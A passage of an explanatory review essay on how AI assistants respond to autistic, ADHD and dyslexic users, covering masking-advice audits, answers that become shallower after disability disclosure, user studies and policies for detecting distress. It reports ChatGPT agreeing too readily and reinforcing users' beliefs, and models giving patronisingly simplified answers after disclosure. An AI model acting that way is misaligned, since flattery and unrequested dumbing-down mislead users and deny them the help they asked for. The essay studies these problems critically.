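The models answered 24 questions, some of which invited advice to mask. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Each model answered with no background information, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus four instructions, one of which was not to advise users to mask or "seem normal". The four profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. The experiment produced 576 answers,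 and two AI judges scored how strongly each one encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT‑5 chat |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Profile | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference to masking advice, while the instructions cut the score by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT‑5. Another passage of the paper gives final scores of 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both reductions nearly half. With the profile, answers did have more headings and far fewer words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". A model can therefore give a neurodivergent user a tidier, more direct answer that still recommends masking.

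Gupta and Buryi wrote the profiles themselves, drawing on earlier research, and no neurodivergent person rated the answers. The AI judges' ratings agreed well on masking but not on whether answers were infantilising or stereotyped, so the paper's suggestion that such faults are rare in these models has little support. The main result also partly measures how well the models follow instructions, since they gave less masking advice when instructed not to give it.

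Giving less advice on masking isn't always better for the user either. With the instructions, one model told the employee that the boss's vagueness was "a them problem, not a you problem". That may be a relief to hear, but an employee who risks losing the job might have good reasons to want tips on passing as normal. The instructions replace one norm the user didn't choose, the majority's, with another, the developer's.

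### Technical answers and newer models

Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues reported in *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (November 2026) that disclosing a disability can also make technical answers shallower. They gave five open-weight models 500 questions from fields such as physics, law and medicine, with and without 26 kinds of disclosure, including "I am autistic" and "I have ADHD". In one example, the user asks about screen reader settings before requesting a derivation of a famous equation for pricing options. The model compares options to insurance and offers to explain the mathematics, whereas it gives the full derivation when the screen reader question is left out.

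The example is striking, but the headline figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers scored how much technical content each answer lost compared with the answer without disclosure, and found an average loss of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the score can't be negative, and a model's second answer to the same question usually omits something from its first, the average would be positive even if disclosure had no effect. A fair test would also compare pairs of answers without disclosure.

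Two other results don't have this flaw. Answers given after disclosure scored 0.86 school grades lower on a standard readability formula, which can move in either direction. In 82% of cases, people who compared pairs of answers thought the one without disclosure gave better access to knowledge. Some simplification therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. In some tests the disclosure came in an earlier exchange about something else, and that exchange could itself have changed the style of the answer.

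The researchers grouped autism, ADHD and dyslexia with other cognitive conditions. Answers to users who disclosed one of these conditions did not reliably lose more content than answers to users who disclosed a physical or sensory disability. Their tone was slightly more patronising, but some of those users' prompts mentioned a wish for plain language.

Upadhyay and colleagues also saw the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3, all from late 2025. They tested these models only on prompts that had produced large effects in the others, so we know that the effect can occur in newer models but not how often. Nobody has repeated the large audit of social advice on these newer models. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the percentages for Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a poor guide to its successors.

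### When is a different answer biased?

Many fairness tests would count it as bias if an assistant changed its response in any way after a user said "I'm autistic". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating all groups alike.

But equal treatment can be wrong. An American shop that bans headwear may apply the ban to a job applicant's baseball cap, though the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice. Wang and colleagues therefore use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions on which a model recognises a distinction that matters. Contextual awareness measures whether it draws distinctions *only* where they matter. Across ten models, they found that existing methods of reducing bias could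 make models worse at recognising real differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to recognise these differences but use a simple rule of treating everyone the same.

These measures work when a law or a statistic settles the answer, but neither can settle whether an autistic person should go for drinks. Wohn and colleagues point out that people who disclose autism usually expect it to make some difference, and that ignoring it could seem dismissive. The same response may feel like bias to one user and personalisation to another.

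An assistant with accurate statistics about autistic people could still give many of them bad advice. Suppose 100 autistic users ask whether to join colleagues at a bar, and 60 would be happier at home while 40 would be happier at the bar. An assistant that tells all of them to stay home gives 40 people the wrong advice, and it discourages them again whenever they ask. It would do better to say what the decision depends on, such as how loud the bar is and whether the user likes the colleagues who are going.

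Testing whether a user's own words can outweigh the label is more useful than testing for equal treatment. An assistant could be asked the same question by three users, one who says "I'm autistic", one who says "Loud bars exhaust me" and one who says "I'm autistic and I love a loud bar". The second user has given a good reason for caution without mentioning autism. If the assistant still tells the third to stay at home, it is following a generalisation about autistic people despite the evidence that user gave. This is bias even if the generalisation is true on average. Preferences that users set in advance would provide the same kind of evidence.

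Giving users what they seem to want is not enough either. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that tailoring an assistant's tone to each person can reinforce what they already believe. For example, someone who avoids every gathering out of fear may be pleased to hear that staying home is fine but be lonelier a year later.

### Culture, race, language and age

Besides neurotype, differences in culture and language can lead a system to misread someone, as the Hadza studies and GPT‑5's uneven scores in Chinese and English suggested.

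Race and age affect how software reads emotions in faces. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones, and one rated Black players as angrier even after she allowed for how much they smiled. Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial programs in 2019 and again in 2020. All four were most accurate on young adults' faces and least accurate on older adults'. These programs are old, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

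The evidence on text shows a smaller effect. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race had only a small advantage, and knowing these details barely helped language models.

These differences can also combine with autism. Wohn and colleagues cite research showing that police and bystanders sometimes see autistic mannerisms as threatening, and that Black autistic men face prejudice for both their race and their autism. Advice not to confront a rude stranger might therefore be overprotective for one autistic user and sensible for another. None of the audits of disclosure tested race and autism together.

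### Is "neurotypical" the right name for the norm?

Critics often call an assistant's default style neurotypical. One of the autistic interviewees said the models' answers read "like neurotypical advice for autistics". The label fits some of the evidence well. In response to the question about acting normal in meetings, the models, when given no special instructions, helped the user meet a standard that most non-autistic people meet without trying.

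Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that assistants apply neurotypical norms. Few people of any neurotype talk with an assistant's constant warmth and numbered lists. When Rizvi and colleagues had models rewrite Reddit sentences while playing an autistic or a neurotypical person, the results were more positive in tone than the originals, by about the same amount in both roles. Some of that difference comes from removing insults, but the tone looks more like an AI company's house style than like either group's way of writing. Some autistic people also prefer the assistant's style to a person's. Wohn and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic workers seeking advice about workplace communication preferred a chatbot to a human adviser, partly for its structure and earnest tone.

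The name also obscures cultural differences. The manager who meant "It might be worth looking at those figures again" as an order was following a convention of certain English-speaking offices. A non-autistic engineer who has just arrived from a country with blunter manners might also miss the order. A model that reads the remark correctly has learned that convention, which many neurotypical people don't share.

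Researchers could test how far the norm is neurotypical by asking autistic and non-autistic people in several countries to rate the same replies. If neurotype predicted the ratings better than country or age did, "neurotypical" would be an accurate name for the norm. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that assistants follow the preferences of their raters and developers, which often suit non-autistic people better.

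Autistic people don't all share the same norms either. Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults to judge independently whether each of 100 sentences was ableist, and the two disagreed on 52. A model trained to match one person's judgments would often have contradicted the other's.

Autism and ADHD can also call for different responses. In Upadhyay and colleagues' test prompts, the autistic user asks for the literal requirements of an assignment, while the user with ADHD wants a task broken into small steps. An assistant that used one "neurodivergent" style for both might give the autistic user a list of small steps without clarifying the requirements. People with both conditions may want both kinds of help. The audits can't show whether models handle the difference well, because NDBench averages its four profiles and Upadhyay and colleagues combine autism, ADHD and dyslexia in one group.

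## What do neurodivergent users say they want?

Many autistic users say they like an assistant that answers directly, doesn't take offence and helps them deal with other people. Users with ADHD more often praise its help with getting things done. Users disagree about whether an assistant that rewrites their messages frees them from masking or does the masking for them. The studies that collect these accounts contain very little about assistants that guess feelings from a face, a voice or a wearable sensor.

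### What autistic users post about ChatGPT

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed posts on Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used GPT‑4o mini to discard irrelevant posts, which left 3,984. One researcher read these, removed posts about other people, such as an autistic husband, and labelled passages that described a benefit or a risk.

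| What users described | Labelled passages |
|---|---|
| Benefit: translating between autistic and non-autistic communication | 86 |
| Benefit: starting, planning and organising tasks | 58 |
| Benefit: exploring or confirming an autistic identity | 50 |
| Benefit: calming down or venting without being judged | 45 |
| Risk: agreement that reinforces false or obsessive beliefs | 18 |
| Risk: losing one's own voice | 16 |
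| Risk: conflict with ethical principles | 16 |

The table shows which subjects came up, not how many users held each view. Benefits outnumber risks by almost five to one, but that doesn't mean five in six autistic users are satisfied. There are fewer than 3,984 first-person accounts, because the researcher removed the posts about other people after that count.

### Overload and relief from masking

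Ma and colleagues quote a user who typed, "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help", and reported that ChatGPT helped. Another said it had calmed them when they were out alone and close to a meltdown, an intense loss of control that can follow overload. Some turned to it to avoid wearing out the people they love. One user was glad to drop the mask, because ChatGPT doesn't take offence at matter-of-fact replies.

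According to Ma and colleagues, Dasom Choi and others reported in 2024 that autistic people valued ChatGPT as a "non-judgmental space" for help with everyday chores. Jung and colleagues found that Reddit users in general also said they valued a listener that doesn't judge, so the wish isn't unique to autistic people. But an autistic person who masks all day may have an extra reason for it.

These users like ChatGPT partly because it doesn't get hurt, bored or tired, as a person might. They may still want it to respond to how they feel, as the user at the pool did when overwhelmed. An assistant can give an overloaded user one short instruction at a time without sounding worried or upset.

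However, the user at the pool named the problem and asked for help, so ChatGPT didn't have to infer anything. The post doesn't show that this person would want an assistant to detect overload from their typing or pulse. Detection might matter more to people who can't put the feeling into words, for example because of alexithymia, but they are also less likely to post about it.

Reading emotion into every message could also spoil what the matter-of-fact user enjoys. If the assistant apologised whenever a message sounded curt, this user would again have to think about how their messages come across, which they were glad to stop doing.

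### Translating tone in both directions

Users ask ChatGPT to soften their messages and to explain the ones they receive. One wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only a vague promise, and that the people relying on the work were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note saying that the user's part was working and the colleague needed to take the lead. Others paste in messages they receive to check for sarcasm or hidden meaning.

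One person used ChatGPT to detect "subtle gaslighting", a form of manipulation that makes people doubt their own perception. This is riskier than using it to soften an email, because ChatGPT has only the messages the user chooses to paste and the user's side of the story. Ma and colleagues had no way to check whether its interpretation was right.

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024) found the same uses earlier, in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*. They searched Reddit communities for discussions of AI between November 2022 and January 2024, and three researchers hand-labelled 1,653 posts, comments and replies from 27 communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. The paper paraphrases users to protect their privacy. One autistic user described ChatGPT as a translator from human to autistic. Another said they relied on it for work emails because it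 knew the subtle rules neurotypical people already seem to know.

*TwIPS* (2024) describes a texting app that eight autistic people tried in a laboratory. They found it a convenient way to clarify messages and a better option than tone indicators, the short tags some people add to show whether they are joking or serious.

In all these cases, the autistic person still does most of the adapting. *TwIPS* recommends sharing the work more fairly among everyone in a conversation, and *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a system that helps neurotypical people understand autistic expression. Ma and colleagues suggest labels that tell recipients a direct message is honest rather than aggressive. But such a label would also be an inference about emotion, and it would be wrong when the sender was angry.

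### When the assistant takes over the user's voice

One user in Ma and colleagues' collection found ChatGPT so helpful that they eventually couldn't send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were talking to people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". Their emails may have been well received, but each success made the problem worse by suggesting that their own way of writing wasn't good enough.

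The most common problem that autistic users mentioned in Carik and colleagues' sample was the lack of a personal voice, but it appeared in only about 3% of the autism entries, many of which didn't discuss problems at all. The complaint that ChatGPT's answers are too neurotypical, which the paper's abstract highlights, appeared in fewer than 2% each of the autism and ADHD entries. These users had good reasons to complain, but the figures don't show that most neurodivergent users feel the same way.

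Some users care much less about keeping their own voice. A dyslexic Redditor asked what use a voice is if the text is full of errors. Someone with ADHD was pleased that ChatGPT had often saved them from embarrassment in difficult discussions with friends. An autistic user compromised by using ChatGPT for professional writing and then editing the result to sound like themselves.

### Agreement that feels like confirmation

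Ma and colleagues count help with identity as a benefit and excessive agreement as a risk, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One user asked ChatGPT for a questionnaire based on clinicians' diagnostic manual and concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic and received a professional diagnosis a year later.

Other users warned against relying on ChatGPT in this way. One wrote that it "is coded to agree with you", and another had persuaded it to call itself "autism-adjacent". The user with the questionnaire may well be autistic, but ChatGPT's agreement adds little evidence, because an assistant that agrees so readily might have said the same to someone who wasn't.

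Ma and colleagues attribute the danger to the idea that autistic users can't tell emotional validation from factual confirmation, but the posts they quote don't support such a broad claim. Under the heading of delusional thinking, they quote people who warn others not to trust ChatGPT or joke about how easily it gives in. These users evidently can tell the difference. Other autistic users may not, but a fair comparison would also need non-autistic users.

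### A chatbot's advice or a person's

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat partners in an early experiment with 11 autistic workers, who brought their own communication problems from work. One partner was based on GPT‑4, and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot. The researchers said both were automated so that participants would feel free to criticise them. Each participant had two sessions of up to ten minutes with each partner.

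Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT‑4. On scales from 1 to 7, it averaged 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for understanding the participant, compared with 4.2 and 4.75 for the student. GPT‑4's speed and longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because the last five participants still rated it higher when the researchers slowed its replies and limited their length.

Participants liked how the advice was delivered more than the advice itself. Nine praised the lists and clear structure, and four liked the polite, conversational tone. The student asked follow-up questions before answering, whereas GPT‑4 answered at once, based on assumptions about the missing context. Seven participants disliked the extra exchanges with the student, and four had less confidence in GPT‑4's advice because of its assumptions.

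Being asked questions can be a problem for some users. An autistic Redditor in Carik and colleagues' study liked the idea of a popular prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a life coach. But the prompt told ChatGPT to ask detailed questions, and questions made this person's mind go blank, so they wrote a different version and shared it.

Jang and colleagues then asked a counsellor who directs a job-training programme for autistic students to review the conversations. She often found GPT‑4's advice similar to her own, and called a suggestion to keep written records of a conflict "perfect". But she also found neurotypical assumptions. The advice to one participant was to start by being approachable, with no explanation of what that meant. She pointed out that neurotypical people would take it to include eye contact, which can be hard for autistic people. GPT‑4's advice also tended to assume that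 conversations would go well, which could leave someone unprepared if a supervisor refused a request for accommodations.

Only two participants told GPT‑4 that they were autistic. Jang and colleagues saw somewhat less neurotypical advice after that, but it didn't disappear. GPT‑4 also suggested disclosing autism at work, which the researchers consider highly questionable because disclosure can expose people to discrimination.

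The disagreement doesn't prove that either side was right. The participants judged the advice within minutes and hadn't tried it at work. There was only one counsellor, and Jang and colleagues note that practitioners often encourage clients to meet existing workplace expectations, which some autistic people reject. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT‑4 is better than a good job coach, since the student had only three years' work experience and some preparation from a practitioner.

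But many participants had no good job coach. Five said they had nobody to rely on for help with communication at work, and one described her husband's advice as "pretty hurtful". Jang and colleagues think the preference for GPT‑4 partly reflects a lack of patience and courtesy in participants' workplaces, and they don't want readers to conclude that autistic people simply prefer talking to robots. *I Embrace My Robot Overlords (and ChatGPT)* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2023) reflects a similar worry. Its writer hesitated to publish such an enthusiastic essay because autistic people's affection for computers is a familiar trope.

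The two participants who didn't prefer GPT‑4 were also reluctant to use it for many of their problems, because they wanted to speak for themselves in conflicts. They were the only two men, which could easily be chance in so small a group. In Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024), Andrew Begel, one of the researchers, says that a chatbot trained specifically for autistic people might avoid giving bad advice, but that some people in the autism community probably wouldn't embrace it.

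### Practical help or emotional support

Carik and colleagues' figures show large differences between communities. Each percentage is the share of labelled posts, comments and replies that described the use.

| Use | Autism | ADHD | Social anxiety | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 7% | 34% | Under 1% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 3% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Communicating with people | 35% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
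| Learning | 7% | 12% | 5% | 20% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |

People in ADHD communities most often described practical help, such as summarising long documents or deciding which task to do first. One person wanted an AI coach to schedule their day and remind them to take breaks. People in autism communities wrote about communication and emotional well-being far more often. An assistant that gave every neurodivergent user the same kind of help, whether comfort or a task list, would suit some of these people badly.

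You can't tell what someone wants from their diagnosis alone. One user with ADHD felt safe venting to ChatGPT when feelings of rejection became too strong, and another preferred it to three therapists who had made them feel like a broken alien. Some autistic users mainly wanted help with code or with organising their thoughts. In *Lived Experience Using AI as an AuDHD Adult*, Furze, an autistic adult with ADHD, sees AI as an assistive technology but also calls it "often a horrible technology for people like me", partly because its training text so often treats neurodivergence as a disease.

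The December 2025 study of mental-health discussions by Li and colleagues also associates ADHD with practical help. They had GPT‑4.1 mini label 38,277 social media posts by condition and by what users said about chatbots. For each combination, they calculated an adjusted standardised residual:

residual = (observed posts − expected posts) / standard error

A residual shows how far the number of posts is above or below what it would be if the condition made no difference. A residual above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In ADHD posts, practical help came up more often than expected (45.7) and emotional support less often (−23.3). In autism posts, practical help (6.1) and constructive feedback (5.0) both came up more often than expected, but the largest of the three residuals was for concern with identity (36.6).

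Residuals grow with the number of posts, and more than twice as many posts about GPT models concerned ADHD as concerned autism, so the residuals don't show that people with ADHD want practical help seven times as much as autistic people do. The −23.3 means that ADHD posts mentioned emotional support less often than the average across all the conditions in the study, which included depression, where it came up unusually often, so it doesn't show that people with ADHD reject emotional support.

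Li and colleagues conclude that both groups use chatbots for practical purposes rather than emotional connection. For autism, this conflicts with Carik and colleagues' finding that more than a quarter of entries concerned emotional well-being. The later study covers more platforms and a longer period, so habits may have changed. But a language model labeled its posts, and it may have missed some in which practical and emotional help overlap, as when a plan for leaving a crowded pool is also comforting.

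Ma and colleagues' collection can't settle the matter independently. The same seven researchers wrote both papers, and they used the same search service and dates on overlapping platforms, so many of the posts are probably the same.

### Being read by a camera, a voice or a sensor

Nearly all these accounts come from people who typed what they wanted the assistant to know. Jang and colleagues' interviews concerned text chatbots, and the Reddit and social media studies could only analyse what people happened to write. None of these studies covers whether users would let an assistant watch their face, analyse their voice or track their pulse, so the absence of refusals does not show that they would. The posts predate the voice models released in 2026, so few of these users can have had much experience of an assistant that responds to tone.

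A few accounts come close to answering this question. Carik and colleagues describe someone with social anxiety who built a chatbot meant to understand and respond to users' emotions and needs. Members of autism communities also shared tools for checking their daily emotions. Some people clearly want help with their feelings from software they have chosen for that purpose.

An autistic Redditor took the opposite view, arguing that AI should not replace the feeling of being seen by another person, precisely because it can say the right thing at the right moment. Inferring emotions more accurately wouldn't address this objection and might strengthen it.

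Six of Jang and colleagues' 11 participants valued privacy and wanted somewhere to ask for advice in confidence. The researchers had told participants to treat the chatbots as separate from any workplace software and said nothing would go back to their employers. The same people might feel very differently about a wristband from their employer that recorded when they were distressed.

Reliance on text accounted for 73% of the problems that people in the dyslexia community described, and some wanted to speak and listen instead. Their voices would also give the assistant more information about their emotions, but people who switch to speech to avoid reading and spelling haven't asked it to assess their mood.

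Some autistic people in Ma and colleagues' collection refuse to use ChatGPT because of its environmental impact and its use of other people's creative work. One acknowledged that ChatGPT could make life easier for autistic people but wrote, "I no longer use it." Another was strongly opposed but later reconsidered. People who refuse on these grounds would still object to an assistant that understood them better.

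### Who is missing

People who choose to post publicly about ChatGPT may have stronger opinions about it than other users. Ma and colleagues expect that their sample mostly represents autistic people who are verbally fluent and comfortable with technology. They couldn't confirm that the writer of any post was autistic, or was a person rather than an AI.

Self-identification is a smaller problem than it may seem, because many autistic adults have no formal diagnosis and excluding them would also distort the results. Chambers and Kelley found that people who identified themselves as autistic wrote the overwhelming majority of posts in a random sample of recent posts from autism forums. But Carik and colleagues also drew on parenting communities, where a post may give a parent's opinion. A mother who writes that ChatGPT calms her son is reporting what she has seen, and he might describe it differently.

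Chat logs can include people who would never post online. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* analyses 348 conversations between a career chatbot and 271 people, 60% of them autistic, along with 15 interviews. Glazko and Cha (2025) instead study neurodivergent "power users" of generative AI through their own experiences. This can reveal more detail, but about fewer and less typical people. Both approaches leave out people who can't use these tools.

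Non-speaking people and people with intellectual disabilities are largely absent from this research. All 11 of Jang and colleagues' participants had at least some college education. In a few of the posts Ma and colleagues collected, users describe using ChatGPT as a substitute voice when they couldn't speak. But someone who temporarily loses speech and can still type may have very different needs from someone who rarely uses words.

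Developers build tools for people who speak little. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* cites a system that helps minimally verbal autistic children and their parents communicate, and communication devices that use language models to greatly reduce the effort of composing a message. These tools help people express what they have decided to say, so their success doesn't show that the same people would want software to infer their distress and report it to someone else.

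Researchers could study this by having a person try a distress-detecting wristband on some days and go without it on others, then choose whether to put it on, using the pictures, signs or devices they normally communicate with. That way, the study wouldn't rely only on written answers or caregivers' opinions. Someone who knew the person well could help the researchers recognise a refusal, such as pulling the wristband off, and the researchers would have to accept it as an answer.

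## Should an assistant guess, ask or wait to be told?

For everyday moods, an assistant should usually ask what help a user wants, or follow preferences the user has already given, rather than act silently on a guess. Silent adaptation is worthwhile only if the assistant reads that particular user well or its mistakes do very little harm. A possible risk of suicide needs a different policy, because the user could die if the assistant misses a warning.

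### Four policies

Suppose someone filling in a benefits form types, "I can't do this. What goes in box 14?" They may be close to tears or just unsure what to enter.

An assistant that ignores emotion only explains box 14. It still acts on what the user states, so it would slow down for someone who wrote "I'm overwhelmed, go slowly."

An assistant that adapts silently might infer that a user is distressed, soften its tone and give only the next step. If the guess is right, the user gets help without having to ask, but a wrong guess leaves them with a less complete answer, and they may not know why.

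An assistant that asks first would explain box 14 and then offer to do the rest of the form one box at a time. The user can say no, but has to read and answer a question in the middle of a task they already find hard.

Under the fourth policy, the user states a preference in advance, such as "When I'm stuck, give me one step at a time." The assistant then knows what help to give, but it may still have to guess whether the user is stuck.

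### A worked example

Suppose two users each have 1,000 chats with an assistant and are distressed in 5% of them. A detector checks every chat for distress. For the first user, it flags 80% of the distressed chats (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The second user writes in a way the detector handles badly, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 70%.

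| In 1,000 chats | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed chats flagged | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Other chats flagged by mistake | 95 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 30% | 8% |

As with the wearables that warn of a child's distress, most alarms are false, even for the first user.

Now let helping a distressed user be worth 3 points and let a wrong adaptation cost 1. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is right, the average value of adapting silently is:

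3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so silent adaptation pays for the first user but not for the second.

Suppose instead that the assistant asks whenever the detector raises an alarm, and adapts only if the user says yes. Each question subtracts 0.2 points. If *r* is the chance that a distressed user recognises their distress, the average value of asking is 3*pr* − 0.2.

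| Average value per alarm | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt silently | 0.19 | −0.68 |
| Ask, if the user always recognises distress | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Ask, if the user recognises it half the time | 0.24 | −0.08 |

Asking is better than silent adaptation for both users because an unnecessary question does less harm than a mistaken adaptation. But the second user gains very little, since the assistant asks 310 questions to help on 25 occasions. Asking is worthwhile for this user only if they recognise their own distress at least 83% of the time. If they recognise it only half the time, as might happen with alexithymia, doing nothing is best.

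The detector is still useful as a reason to ask. Asking in all 1,000 chats would cost 200 points and gain at most 150.

The best choice also depends on whether users speak up unprompted. Suppose the second user always recognises distress and says so in 10 of the 50 distressed chats. The detector would catch about 20 of the other 40, gaining 60 points, but the questions would lose 61, so waiting to be told would be slightly better than asking.

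A developer who looks only at the average user could easily choose the wrong policy. With nine users like the first and one like the second, silent adaptation gains a combined 225 points for the nine and loses 210 for the tenth. The total is positive, so a company might launch the feature and never notice how much one user in ten loses.

### What the example leaves out

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can alter the answer. If the penalty for a question were 0.25 instead of 0.2, asking would no longer be worthwhile for the second user. The example also treats every question as equally annoying, though the three-hundredth is probably more annoying than the first.

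It assumes there is only one kind of distress, that the same adaptation always helps, and that calm users never say yes by mistake. It leaves out any harm from having software examine every message. It does account for the harm of missing someone's distress, because the 3 points measure the difference between helping and doing nothing.

Our largest simplification is to assume we know each detector's error rates. A real assistant would have to learn them for each user, which requires a reliable sign of when its guesses were wrong.

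### When there may be a risk of suicide

Suicidal thoughts are much rarer than ordinary distress, and failing to respond to them can do far more harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or five in every 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector with the first user's error rates would flag four of those five, along with about 1,000 other messages, so only about one alarm in 250 would be right.

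An unnecessary helpline notice mainly causes a moment's annoyance, so showing one to everyone flagged can be worthwhile, even though acting on such alarms would be foolish with the values used above. It is worthwhile if the benefit of reaching a person at risk is more than 250 times as large as the harm of that annoyance. With the second user's error rates, the threshold rises to about 1,200 times, which many people would still accept to prevent a death.

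Real detectors may be much more accurate than this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

More drastic responses need better evidence. A mistaken message to a relative could expose something private or damage the user's trust in the assistant, so it is reasonable that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature requires consent in advance and a human review before each alert.

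Waiting to be told is a poor policy when a user may be at risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the company Mpathic as saying that "most people don't say 'I'm at risk' directly" but show it through subtle behaviour over time. Asking is reasonable, but someone at risk may deny it, so the assistant can give a helpline number in the same reply as the question.

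A detector that reads someone badly can both raise false alarms and miss real distress. The second user gets three times as many false alarms as the first, and the detector misses half of the second user's real distress. An autistic person who describes a plan to die in a level, factual tone might get less help than someone who sounds desperate. Developers should therefore test for missed distress as well as false alarms.

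### What ChatGPT and Claude do

For ordinary moods, ChatGPT mostly adapts silently. OpenAI's release notes describe updates in early 2026 that made its default model better at matching its tone to the conversation. Users can also choose a base style in the settings and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and gives this as one reason for the specific rules in its Model Spec.

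OpenAI has added more rules about distress since 2025. In October of that year, it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under the extended section, the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. A new section on respecting real-world ties discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In December, OpenAI added principles for teenagers, which encourage the assistant to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. The August 2026 revision clarifies how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

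Other parts of ChatGPT respond to distress without asking the user. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models better able to handle them. It told users which model was answering only if they asked.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. For example, a question about medicine doses could mean something different if the user had talked the day before about wanting to die. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

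These summaries are a sensible way to track signs that emerge slowly, but they are also silent inferences. The announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in OpenAI's tests, which suggests some contain errors.

In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, users see a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. Anthropic also trains Claude to respond with care and suggest human support.

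The classifier is deliberately broad. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm says that the banner can also appear when users are worried about someone else or are discussing fiction that centres on suicide. A novelist who sees it while working on a chapter can ignore the offer of help, so this is a fairly minor mistake, if it is one at all.

### How often do these systems get it wrong?

Both companies have published test results, but these measure how often a model's replies met the company's standard, not how often its detector was right.

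| Test | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations about suicide or self-harm | 91% (GPT‑5, October 2025) | 77% (previous GPT‑5) |
| OpenAI: other difficult mental-health conversations | 92% (GPT‑5, October 2025) | 27% (previous GPT‑5) |
| Anthropic: single messages showing clear risk | 98.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 97.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Anthropic: longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

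The companies used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable. Failures should be rarer in everyday use than in OpenAI's test, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Claude's lower score in longer conversations is more worrying than its score on single messages, since people often reveal distress gradually.

OpenAI reports that its May 2026 changes improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. It gives no starting level, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

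Neither company gives the sensitivity or specificity of its detector in these accounts. The nearest figure is Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate of 0.075% for harmless requests on these topics. This is reassuring for someone researching suicide prevention, but it doesn't measure how often users see an unnecessary banner. The results also don't show whether the systems work equally well for autistic and non-autistic users.

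Experts often disagree about what a good reply is. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means a model usually follows OpenAI's standard, which some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, gives a less favourable independent assessment. It credits Claude with providing crisis resources but says Claude often fails to balance giving information, listening and referring people elsewhere. The assessment concerns teenagers, whom Anthropic doesn't allow to use Claude.ai.

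### Guesses that users can see and correct

An assistant can make silent adaptation safer by showing what it has changed. It might give the person with the benefits form a short answer followed by "I've kept this brief" and a button for the full explanation.

This reduces the harm from a mistake. If pressing the button loses the user 0.2 points, compared with 1 point for an unnoticed wrong adaptation, acting on an alarm is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than about a 6% chance of being right. The second user's alarms have an 8% chance, slightly above that threshold. The benefit is only 0.06 points per alarm, but it doesn't depend on the user recognising their distress.

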